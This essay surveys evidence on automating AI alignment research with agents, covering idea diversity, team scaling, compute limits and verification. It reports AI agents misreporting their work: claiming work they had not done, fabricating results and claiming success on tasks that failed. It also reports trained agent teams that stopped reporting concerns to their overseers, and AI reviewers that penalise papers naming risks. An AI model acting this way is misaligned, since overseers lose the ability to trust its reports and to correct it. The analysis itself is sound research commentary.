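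The most relevant result for alignment research is that about 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. The instructions encouraged this pattern to some extent, and the share of new questions was much higher in sociology and business. The pattern also matches the division of labor in Anthropic's studies, where people chose the problems.

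### When agents discuss their ideas

Many systems have agents talk to one another in the hope that discussion will produce ideas no single agent would have had. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this with groups of agents that discussed a topic for several rounds and then wrote a joint proposal. For each type of group, they ran 50 discussions on each of 20 machine learning topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3.

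Going from three agents to seven lowered the number of distinct ideas per agent from 1.03 to 0.47. Each discussion produced one proposal, however many agents took part, so both figures are based on sets of 50 proposals. The average Vendi score, which measures the diversity of those proposals, rose slightly from 3.09 to 3.32. The ratio fell because the first score was divided by three and the second by seven. It doesn't measure how many distinct ideas seven agents would have had if they had worked separately.

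In the study, more than doubling the number of agents in a discussion widened the range of proposals by only 7%, so adding agents is an inefficient way to get variety. The score for variety was highest with six agents, at 3.37. Topics that started with a wide range of proposals gained no more than narrow ones, so a shortage of possible ideas probably does not explain the small increase.

The roles that agents play seem to matter more than their number. In the table, the Vendi scores cover all 20 topics together, and a language model rated the quality and workability of a sample of proposals out of 10:

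| Group | Vendi score | Quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader with junior collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The experts from different fields had the narrowest range of ideas, although one might expect them to disagree the most. Their 924 proposal titles contained 729 different words, fewer than the 958 in the students' 632 titles. In neuroscience, the experts kept returning to computer models of how connections between brain cells change.

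The transcripts suggest a reason why groups with a leader converged. In about 61% of those discussions, a collaborator opened with a phrase such as "Building on", while in fewer than 1% a collaborator opened by disagreeing. The final proposal often just combined the topics the leader had assigned at the start.

Follow-up experiments in the same paper show that the way agents communicate affects the range of their proposals, but make it hard to draw a general rule about which setup is best. When Chen, Tong and colleagues varied only the agents' seniority and the way they took turns, senior researchers scored 3.13 per topic and students 2.24, the reverse of the ranking in the table. They also had agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, to stop them from copying the first speaker. According to the paper's conclusion, this technique consistently increases diversity, but in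 this experiment it reduced the senior groups' score from 3.13 to 2.67, with a drop on all 20 topics, and did not reliably change the students' score.

### From proposals to actual research

A novel proposal can still fail when someone tries it. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, trace the debate to a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which more than 100 language-processing researchers took part. Reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human ones, but the model had generated thousands of ideas, many of them duplicates. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out the ideas, and the model's looked weaker than they had on paper. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but their results are still a reason for caution about studies that only look at proposals, like the two discussed earlier in this section.

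More recently, Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

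Graders observed this reliance on first attempts on a small set of tasks, and they did not count distinct ideas. But it matters for returns to effort in a way that average distance does not capture, because an agent that settles on the first workable idea will not use a larger budget to search more widely.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, where the pattern is easier to measure. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and a simple classification sorts these decks into 32 types. In games meant for exploration, each model's most common type made up between 50% and 100% of its decks, and newer models did not clearly try more types. A game is only a rough stand-in for research, but the agents explored little even though they had an explicit chance to.

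A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes how OpenAI's researchers answered when the company asked them where the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. The safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. People may overrate their own part in joint work, so these answers are weak evidence about what the agents can do.

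### Ways to widen the search

The easiest remedy is to ask for originality, but this does not seem to work well. Every framework that Tang and Yang tested already did so. Agents in one of them, Agent Laboratory, had instructions to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were farther from the starting papers than any other framework's, with a distance of 0.382, but they were also the most similar to one another. Chen, Tong and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between instructions to explore freely and instructions to focus on particular points.

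Letting agents search the literature helped on one measure, how far their ideas moved from the starting papers. The framework without a search tool scored lowest, at 0.265, while the other four ranged from 0.313 to 0.382. But the framework without search covered slightly more of the next year's common topics than any of the others.

Anthropic's April study, where the agents worked on separate experiments, better supports assigning each agent a different direction. The leaders in the discussion groups also assigned directions, but each group then had to merge everything into one proposal. Dividing the work probably helps only if the agents can pursue their directions separately long enough to get results.

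Mixing different models is another option, since their weights and training data differ. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from two different models was 0.570, compared with 0.554 overall. This closes only about a third of the gap to human papers, possibly because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

Chen, Tong and colleagues found a bigger effect when they built groups from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of simulated students scored 3.40 per topic, compared with 2.75 for groups running on DeepSeek-V3 alone, and the score rose on 19 of 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, scores rose 34% for expert groups and fell 4% for student groups. This test probably understates the benefit, because it had 25 proposals per topic where the baseline had 50, and smaller sets tend to have lower Vendi scores. Neither test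 shows that mixing models caused the gain, because the researchers did not report scores for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. One of them might produce a wider range of ideas than DeepSeek-V3 does.

A novelty filter discards ideas that are too close to ones already chosen. Xu and colleagues built one for a community of 95 AI researchers. A language model writes several candidate directions for each person and rates how well each one suits them. The system then repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest value of

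fit − λ × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbor fell from 0.663 to 0.608, and the average fit stayed at 99.9% of its previous level. Some fall in similarity was inevitable, because the filter penalizes the same kind of similarity that the test measures. The more useful finding is that it cost so little in fit, at least in the language model's judgment.

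A filter like this could save an automated researcher a lot of computing power, since comparing two proposals takes far less than training a model on each. But it can only choose among the ideas that agents generate, so if they have only ten distinct ideas about a problem, removing the duplicates will leave ten.

Experiments can also help an agent stop repeating similar ideas, because a bad result gives it a reason to try something else. But agents do not always change direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two long runs in which agents reviewed their own work and found many of the faults that experts later pointed out, but then added caveats to their findings and persisted with unpromising directions. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

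When feedback works, it can make agents' ideas more alike. A leaderboard shows every agent which method is ahead, and the easiest way to beat that method is to modify it. In Anthropic's August study, teams that began with different ideas ended up using little more than one family of methods.

### When breadth is worth paying for

That convergence did no visible harm, and a broader start did not raise the August teams' scores. Other results count against treating diversity as a goal in itself. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of any model in Tang and Yang's study and the highest estimated impact. The narrowest discussion groups received the highest quality ratings. Chen, Tong and colleagues themselves consider low diversity appropriate for tasks with a right answer, and warn that forcing more diversity may lead models to make things up.

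How much a team gains from trying several families of methods depends largely on how likely its favorite approach is to work. Suppose that approach has a 95% chance of success on a well-studied problem. Trying three other families can then add at most five percentage points. On an unsolved problem, each family might have only a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, a team succeeds 10% of the time with one family, 34% with four, and 57% with eight.

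Anthropic studied convergence most closely on sycophancy and jailbreaks. These problems are closer to the first case, because the agents could start from published methods that already worked to some extent. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems for which no such method exists. Weak-to-strong supervision, where assigned directions seemed to help, also had published methods, but they had worked poorly.

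Even on unsolved problems, a team with a fixed budget that tries more families of methods can put less work into each. If a method needs a hundred rounds of adjustment before it shows promise, eight half-finished attempts may be worth less than one finished attempt. The right balance between breadth and depth also depends on how long each test takes. Testing a duplicate idea hardly matters if it takes half an hour of chip time, but if each test means training a large model for a week, testing five copies of one idea wastes a month of computing.

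Repetition is hardest to notice when agents choose what to study. If a team of agents keeps trying one family of methods on a fixed benchmark, its score will at least stop rising. But if the same agents proposed the benchmarks and all overlooked the same kind of failure, every score could keep improving without revealing the gap. There is also the least evidence that current agents can provide variety when choosing what to study, since only about one in ten of the ideas in Tang and Yang's study introduced a new question.

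## How much is gained by running more agents at once

Even agents that never repeated one another's work could not all be useful at the same time. Some steps have to happen in order, so extra agents have to wait. Agents also have to divide the work, keep track of one another's results and combine them. And since most ideas in AI research need an experiment, agents compete for computing power.

### Steps that have to happen in order

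In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much sequential steps hold back a group of workers:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here, s is the share of the job that must be done in sequence and N is the number of workers. If a quarter of a job is sequential, eight workers finish it 2.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than four times as fast.

Experiments have to run in sequence when each is designed using the results of the one before. In Anthropic's August study, a training run took about half an hour, so at most 96 runs could follow one another in 48 hours. A thousand extra agents would have added more sequences without making any of them longer. If each test took a week, a sequence could include at most 52 tests in a year.

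Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Better tools can relax this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

### A ceiling on useful effort

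The research production function has no such ceiling. With λ, the exponent for losses from parallel work, at a pessimistic 0.4, a lab could still make research a thousand times faster by running about 32 million times as many agents. Trammell considers this implausible and adds another input, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results back together. Useful effort is then whichever is scarcer:

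useful effort = min(S, C)

where S is the effort available and C is the most that current parallelization technology can absorb. If today's tools let 200 agents work productively on a problem, the 201st adds nothing until the tools improve. Improving them is also research, and it runs into the same limits.

Trammell mainly asks whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway growth, and finds three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling never matters and the older models are right. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

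He does not estimate which case applies, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. He guesses that in the past the ceiling rose fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little from historical estimates of λ about what happens when researchers are abundant, because the ceiling was seldom the limiting factor in the data.

Far more agents than people may be able to work usefully on a project at once. New copies can begin with the same knowledge and project history, and can read one another's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time jump from this.

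He proposes measuring the ceiling directly by having larger and larger groups of agents work together on one problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or spend their time coordinating. Then they would improve the coordination tools and see whether that size changes. Several teams have run parts of this experiment on other tasks.

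### From one agent to eight

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one, two, four and eight agents on 30 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The score is a percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that the agents' solution beats. A coordinating program keeps every solution found so far and gives each free agent one of the better ones to improve, or occasionally two to combine. Each agent has its own data-center chip and works without waiting for the others to finish.

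The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), with g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank, N the number of agents and t the time in hours. The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, and they reproduce the measured scores if the logarithms are to base 10. In the table, each measured score has the formula's prediction in parentheses:

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
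|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 (41.5) | 56.8 (57.4) | 63.5 (63.0) |
| 4 | 56.9 (54.7) | 71.2 (69.7) | 76.5 (74.4) |
| 8 | 59.9 (59.6) | 71.8 (73.8) | 76.0 (78.0) |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores. However, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which returns have to diminish and the score has to approach 100 as either agents or hours increase, so the close fit doesn't show that returns diminish. The form also rules out a ceiling like Trammell's by assumption.

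The measured scores are consistent with such a ceiling. Going from one agent to four added 13 to 16 points at every stage. Going from four to eight added 3.0 points after three hours and 0.6 after a day, but after three days eight agents scored half a point lower than four. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between four and eight agents fit both the formula's smooth curve and the possibility that four were already enough. For 72 hours, the formula predicts a score of 86 with 100 agents and 89 with 1,000, but nobody ran more than eight.

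Hambardzumyan and colleagues also use the formula to divide a fixed budget of C chip-hours between agents and time:

best N = √(γC/β)

With 576 chip-hours, enough to run eight agents for 72 hours, the rule gives 18 agents for 32 hours. The predicted score barely changes, from 78.0 to 78.5, so the benefit is finishing in less than half the time. The rule uses a square root because agents and hours enter the formula in the same way. No experiment tested the rule with 18 agents.

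There is some direct evidence that parallel work wasted little in this system. Eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9, and one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8 with the same number of chip-hours. That gap is within the error, but it grew to 7.5 points at 144 chip-hours. The researchers suggest that a group keeps several lines of work going and so is less likely to get stuck on one.

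Running eight agents helped much more when they shared solutions. In the last row of the table, eight agents started from scratch each time without seeing earlier work, and the system kept the best solution. After 72 hours they had reached 65.2, compared with 63.5 for a single agent that built on its own solutions. The other seven chips had made the search faster without taking it much further. With sharing, the same eight chips reached 76.0. In Trammell's terms, a shared store of solutions is a parallelization technology, and here it added about 11 points.

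Every agent came with a chip, so the experiment cannot separate the value of more agents from the value of more computing power. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search may help partly because it gives the model more chances to remember one.

The researchers also tested whether the curve applies to a newer model. They kept the earlier value of β, refitted the curve's other two parameters on runs with one and two agents, and predicted the scores of eight-agent runs with a typical error of 3.6 points. They infer that the gain from adding agents depends more on how the group is organized than on the model. If so, a lab could forecast a large run from two small ones, but the evidence comes from one pair of closely related models.

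### Teams that divide the work

Each AIRA2 agent tries to solve the whole problem. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) studied agents that split a problem up. A lead agent plans the work and brings in up to eight specialists, all copies of one model with 120 billion parameters, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. The researchers trained the model for this, rewarding every member for the team's result. They also tried a single agent that had to write as much as the eight-specialist team, and eight agents that worked separately before another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

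| Task | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent, same amount of writing | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Hard web searches (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
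| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Long research and engineering tasks (EdgeBench) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 18.1 | – | – |

The best team size depends on how easily the job divides. Professional work and research reports can be divided into sections, and their scores kept rising up to eight specialists. Scores peaked at four for proofs and at two for software repair, where the largest team did worse than one agent. Zarov and colleagues cite a similar case from an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, in which 16 agents were building a compiler together. Extra agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same bug.

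EdgeBench is the closest of these tasks to automated research, with open-ended problems that run for up to 12 hours. The single agent led at first, while the teams were still hiring and planning. Teams of two and four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead, but by only about one point at the end. The eight-specialist team never gained a lasting lead.

Much of the benefit came from using more computation, which a single agent can also do. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat a lone agent, making the lone agent write as much as the team recovered about four-fifths of the gain. But the team was about three times as fast overall, taking 48 minutes on an average olympiad proof compared with 132 for the lone agent. Between 26% and 50% of the team's writing was in the longest chain of steps that had to be done in order, which by Amdahl's law limits the speedup to between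 two and four times.

Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every agent had to coordinate with every other, the share would grow in proportion to the number of colleagues and reach 96% with eight specialists. The teams avoided this by using a hierarchy. During training, lead agents increasingly hired a chief engineer whose work the others consulted, and specialists read the chief engineer's records 15 times as often as one another's.

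Coordination explains only part of the shortfall, even when it takes 30% of the agents' time. Nine agents that spend 70% of their time on the task do as much task work as 6.3 agents that never coordinate. Two agents that spend 88% of their time on the task do as much as 1.8, so task time grows 3.6-fold when the team grows 4.5-fold. Yet the team with eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as many lines of code as the team with one specialist. Waiting and duplicated work may account for some of the rest, and some jobs had a fixed size.

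The last explanation has some support. When agents built something to a fixed specification, code output grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.31, but on open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66. Zarov and colleagues calculate that, because this count leaves out the lead agent, output exactly proportional to the size of the whole team would give an exponent of 0.73. So on open-ended tasks, output may have grown almost in proportion to team size. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and these exponents are not estimates of λ.

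Models also seem able to learn teamwork. With eight specialists, the trained model beat its own solo score by an average of 3.6 points over 16 benchmarks. Two other models in the same setup scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower as teams than alone. Training may have increased the amount of effort the model can use productively, but Zarov and colleagues consider it possible that the other models were just unfamiliar with the tools.

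As a side effect, the training made teams less likely to report concerns. In one test, a team could take control away from a human committee, and no agent ever did. Early in training, every team reported its concerns to an independent inspector, but from halfway through training at most 7% of teams reported to either the inspector or the committee. The researchers suspect that the model never learned to report to outsiders because nothing in training rewarded it. A lab that trained teams of automated researchers this way could get faster work but hear about fewer of the problems in that work.

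Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers much larger teams, ranging from one to a hundred agents, on tasks lasting 24 hours. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. The hundred agents could interact only by sending one another messages, but on a task of translating mathematics into a form a computer can check, they settled into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as deputies to the leader. On a task of building a knowledge base, the team's structure stayed flat.

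### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

The largest reported team, about 10,000 agents, solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI in September 2026. The problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics until then, was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent.

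OpenAI did not try the problem with 1,000 agents, or with one, so we can't tell from this result how much the last 9,000 added or whether adding agents always helps. People also did some of the coordination. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers decided which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups.

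Wide search also helps more in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a finished proof step by step. Suppose each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. One agent will almost certainly fail, while 10,000 will produce about ten correct proofs, and a proof checker will find them among the failures. If the only check is instead a reviewer who mistakenly accepts 1% of failed attempts, the ten real successes will be mixed with about 100 false ones, and adding agents will increase both in the same proportion.

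The smaller experiments show the same dependence on checking. Eight separate attempts beat the Avalon-M1 team on hard web searches, by 35.8 to 28.0, because one of the eight often found the answer and the selector could identify it. On professional work, where no single attempt was likely to be complete, the separate attempts lost by 25.2 to 37.0. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let their agents score their own solutions, instead of using a fixed hidden test, the group's result stayed at about 57 between the first day and the third. Alignment researchers can run many agents at once on tasks with easily checked results, such as closing a benchmark gap, but much of their work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

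### When experiments are the scarce input

A lab with unlimited agents and perfect coordination would still have a limited number of chips. How much that matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labor from people or agents, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is high if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing smaller experiments or getting more out of old results. It is zero if compute and labor must be used in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

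Suppose compute, labor and output all start at 1, with equal weights, and the lab then gets a hundred times as much labor but no more chips:

| Elasticity σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labor could not raise output above 2. Depending on the elasticity, which nobody knows well, a hundredfold increase in agents could have anywhere from no effect to a very large effect on a lab.

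Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the labs changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. A lab that responds by buying much more compute per researcher is treating the two as substitutes.

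In the basic version, the elasticity is about 2.6, so abundant agents could make up for scarce chips. The other version measures compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models of the time. Those models grew so quickly that cheaper chips did not make such experiments cheaper. The estimate then falls to about −0.1, effectively zero, which would make extra agents nearly useless without extra chips. A true elasticity cannot be negative, which suggests that little can be concluded from the histories of four companies. The two estimates differ because they define an experiment differently, so more data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

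In alignment research, the gain from running more agents probably varies by project. Anthropic's August agents learned a lot from half-hour experiments on small models, and in work like that, a clever design can replace a good deal of computing. But when the April team applied a method developed on small models to Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no measurable improvement. If researchers can trust only experiments on the largest models, the pessimistic estimate applies.

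Agents can ease a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, where either an AI model or a person designs experiments and draws conclusions, and the same coding agent runs the experiments in both cases. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

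In the CES example with an elasticity of 0.5, making each chip-hour count for 2.3 would raise output from 1.98 to 4.5, a bigger gain than the hundredfold increase in labor achieved. When compute is the bottleneck, a lab has more to gain from agents with better research taste than from more agents. The eight tasks were not drawn from alignment in particular, so the size of the gain for alignment research is uncertain.

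Anthropic's experience has been more modest. In the system card, the company describes Opus 5.5 as far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and reports no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Scarce chips, coordination overhead, or the agents' weaknesses could explain this.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

The limits described so far apply to research of any kind, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has argued that alignment is an especially bad case. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), he says that researchers stack if a team four times the size finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people able to lead alignment research don't stack, because each has a different intuition about the problem and pursues a different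 direction. Assistants can perhaps double a leader's speed, but Soares had tried several ways to get multiple leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

He illustrates the consequence with a deliberately crude model. If every research direction would lead to a solution, but only after 30 years of study, then pursuing a thousand at once still takes 30 years. Progress in this model requires serial time, meaning years that follow one after another, and hiring more researchers does not reduce the amount needed.

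One reply is that research directions differ, and a field needs only one of them to succeed. Soares accepts that this helps, but doubts it helps much. The time saved depends on whether any direction could succeed quickly. If the time required is equally likely to be anything between 20 and 40 years, the quickest of ten independent directions takes about 22 years on average, and the quickest of a hundred still takes more than 20. But if the times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, the quickest of ten takes three years on average. Directions may also fail altogether, so trying more of them could raise the chance that at least one works, which would be valuable even if it saved no time.

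Copies of one model tend to pursue the same ideas, whereas the human leaders Soares describes have different intuitions and pursue different ones. This makes the copies worse at exploring ten directions, but it removes Soares's main reason for thinking that researchers cannot join forces. A lab can make a hundred copies of an agent with a promising intuition and give them all the notes so far. Trammell also sees a drawback in this similarity, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make agents more varied than human teams by training copies differently.

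Running more copies of an agent does not speed up steps that must be done in sequence, but a faster model finishes them sooner and a better one may need fewer. Suppose that 20 of Soares's 30 years are spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If agents think ten times as fast, the path takes 12 years. It can never take less than 10 with the same experiments, because faster thinking does not shorten a training run. If better judgment also halved the number of experiments needed, the path would take seven years.

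## Checking results and combining evidence

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. Suppose a project spends 90% of its time producing results and 10% on people checking them. Agents then make the first part a hundred times faster, while the checking takes as long as before:

speedup = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

The whole project goes only about 9.2 times as fast, and checking now takes up 92% of the total time. Making production another hundred times faster would raise the speedup to just under 10, while halving the checking time instead would raise it to 17.

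This is Amdahl's law again, with human checking as the part that does not speed up. A lab can hire more reviewers, but few people are qualified to judge alignment research. The example also assumes that an agent's result takes no longer to check than a person's. If checking took twice as long, the speedup would fall to 4.8. A lab could avoid the delay by checking less carefully, but then it would accept more wrong results.

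### More ideas than scientists can test

Something like this is already happening in science more broadly. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running physical experiments or collecting data.

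Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking loses an hour and 45 minutes, so most of the gain can remain.

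These are self-reports from people recruited through online panels, where heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. A longer backlog also gives a scientist more ideas to choose from, so it is not necessarily bad. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He also expects faster progress in fields where researchers can test everything on a computer. Most alignment experiments run entirely on computers, so alignment researchers don't have to wait for a wet lab, but they still have to judge what the results mean.

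Since October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, in the server's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

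The Russian news outlet The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those two years. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have to spend time on them too. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council blames a fairly small share of authors who send in many poor papers. A careless author can still submit two papers a month, so the limit reduces the moderators' work without helping them tell good papers from bad ones. It also delays careful authors who have more than two good papers ready. Moderators only screen papers, and checking whether the results are right would take far longer.

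### Papers that only look finished

Many errors in agents' papers are basic. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

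The agents knew the conditions in advance, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. Lee and colleagues found that the agents checked their own work too leniently and often narrowed the task without being told to. A single failed item was enough for a paper to fail the integrity check, so the 114 papers were not all fabricated from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. The automated judge that graded the papers also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so it may have favored that model's papers.

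Writing a paper took an agent about 14 hours on average, and grading it took the judge about 28 minutes. Checking may still be the bottleneck, because the grading time leaves out the hardest part, which the scientists had already done by deciding what a successful paper would have to establish. An AI model drafted the detailed conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. About half of the projects were exploratory, with no single score to improve, so without those conditions the judge would have had little to grade against. The conditions were minimum requirements, and a paper could meet them all without being good science.

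*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases the benchmark's creators inspected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none of its results had passed verification. Building compulsory checks into the system solved the problem after instructions alone had failed to.

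Replacing human reviewers with AI would remove much of the delay, but the survey also reports that AI reviewers overrate papers written by language models and mark down papers that point out risks. A lab that relied on these reviewers would favor papers that leave out their own weaknesses.

### Three grades of research

A program can catch an invented number by comparing a paper with its experiment logs. How much else a program can check depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three grades, from easiest to hardest to evaluate:

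| Grade | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | See whether a measured score improved | Reducing how often a model exploits flawed tests |
| Ordinary empirical science | See whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual work | Think and argue about it | Judging a safety strategy that nobody can test yet |

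This scheme classifies research as conceptual based on how people evaluate it, not how much imagination it takes to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it belongs in the middle row because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Work can also move up the table, as some purely speculative ideas about deceptive AI did when models became capable enough for researchers to test them.

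Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two grades because people have a good record of evaluating empirical science. Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study, since they can rerun a model, change its internals and get results at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual work. Philosophers and long-term forecasters have long disagreed without settling much, so human approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

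His plan is to automate the first two grades and use them to improve the evaluation of the third. Part of the plan concerns scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Automated researchers could test many forms of it on questions with known answers. For example, one AI could argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, to see whether a judge who doesn't already know the answer picks the right one. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them.

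The other part concerns the agent that did the work. In Carlsmith's analogy, a detective believes a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent so much detail, and would have less reason to believe the same alibi from a far better liar. To learn how far to trust an agent on work they can't check, researchers could train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. They could also use interpretability to look for signs of deception, although agents that do interpretability research sometimes misread their own measurements.

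All of this evidence would come from questions that people can eventually answer, and the plan depends on the evidence also applying to questions that they can't. A method of debate that helps physicists judge string theory may not help anyone judge an untested safety strategy. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He suggests partial substitutes, such as having a model forecast events from after its training data ends, or predict events in a simulated society.

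He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances. But deciding whether to trust such an AI would require combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, which he considers a partly conceptual task.

### Errors that survive review

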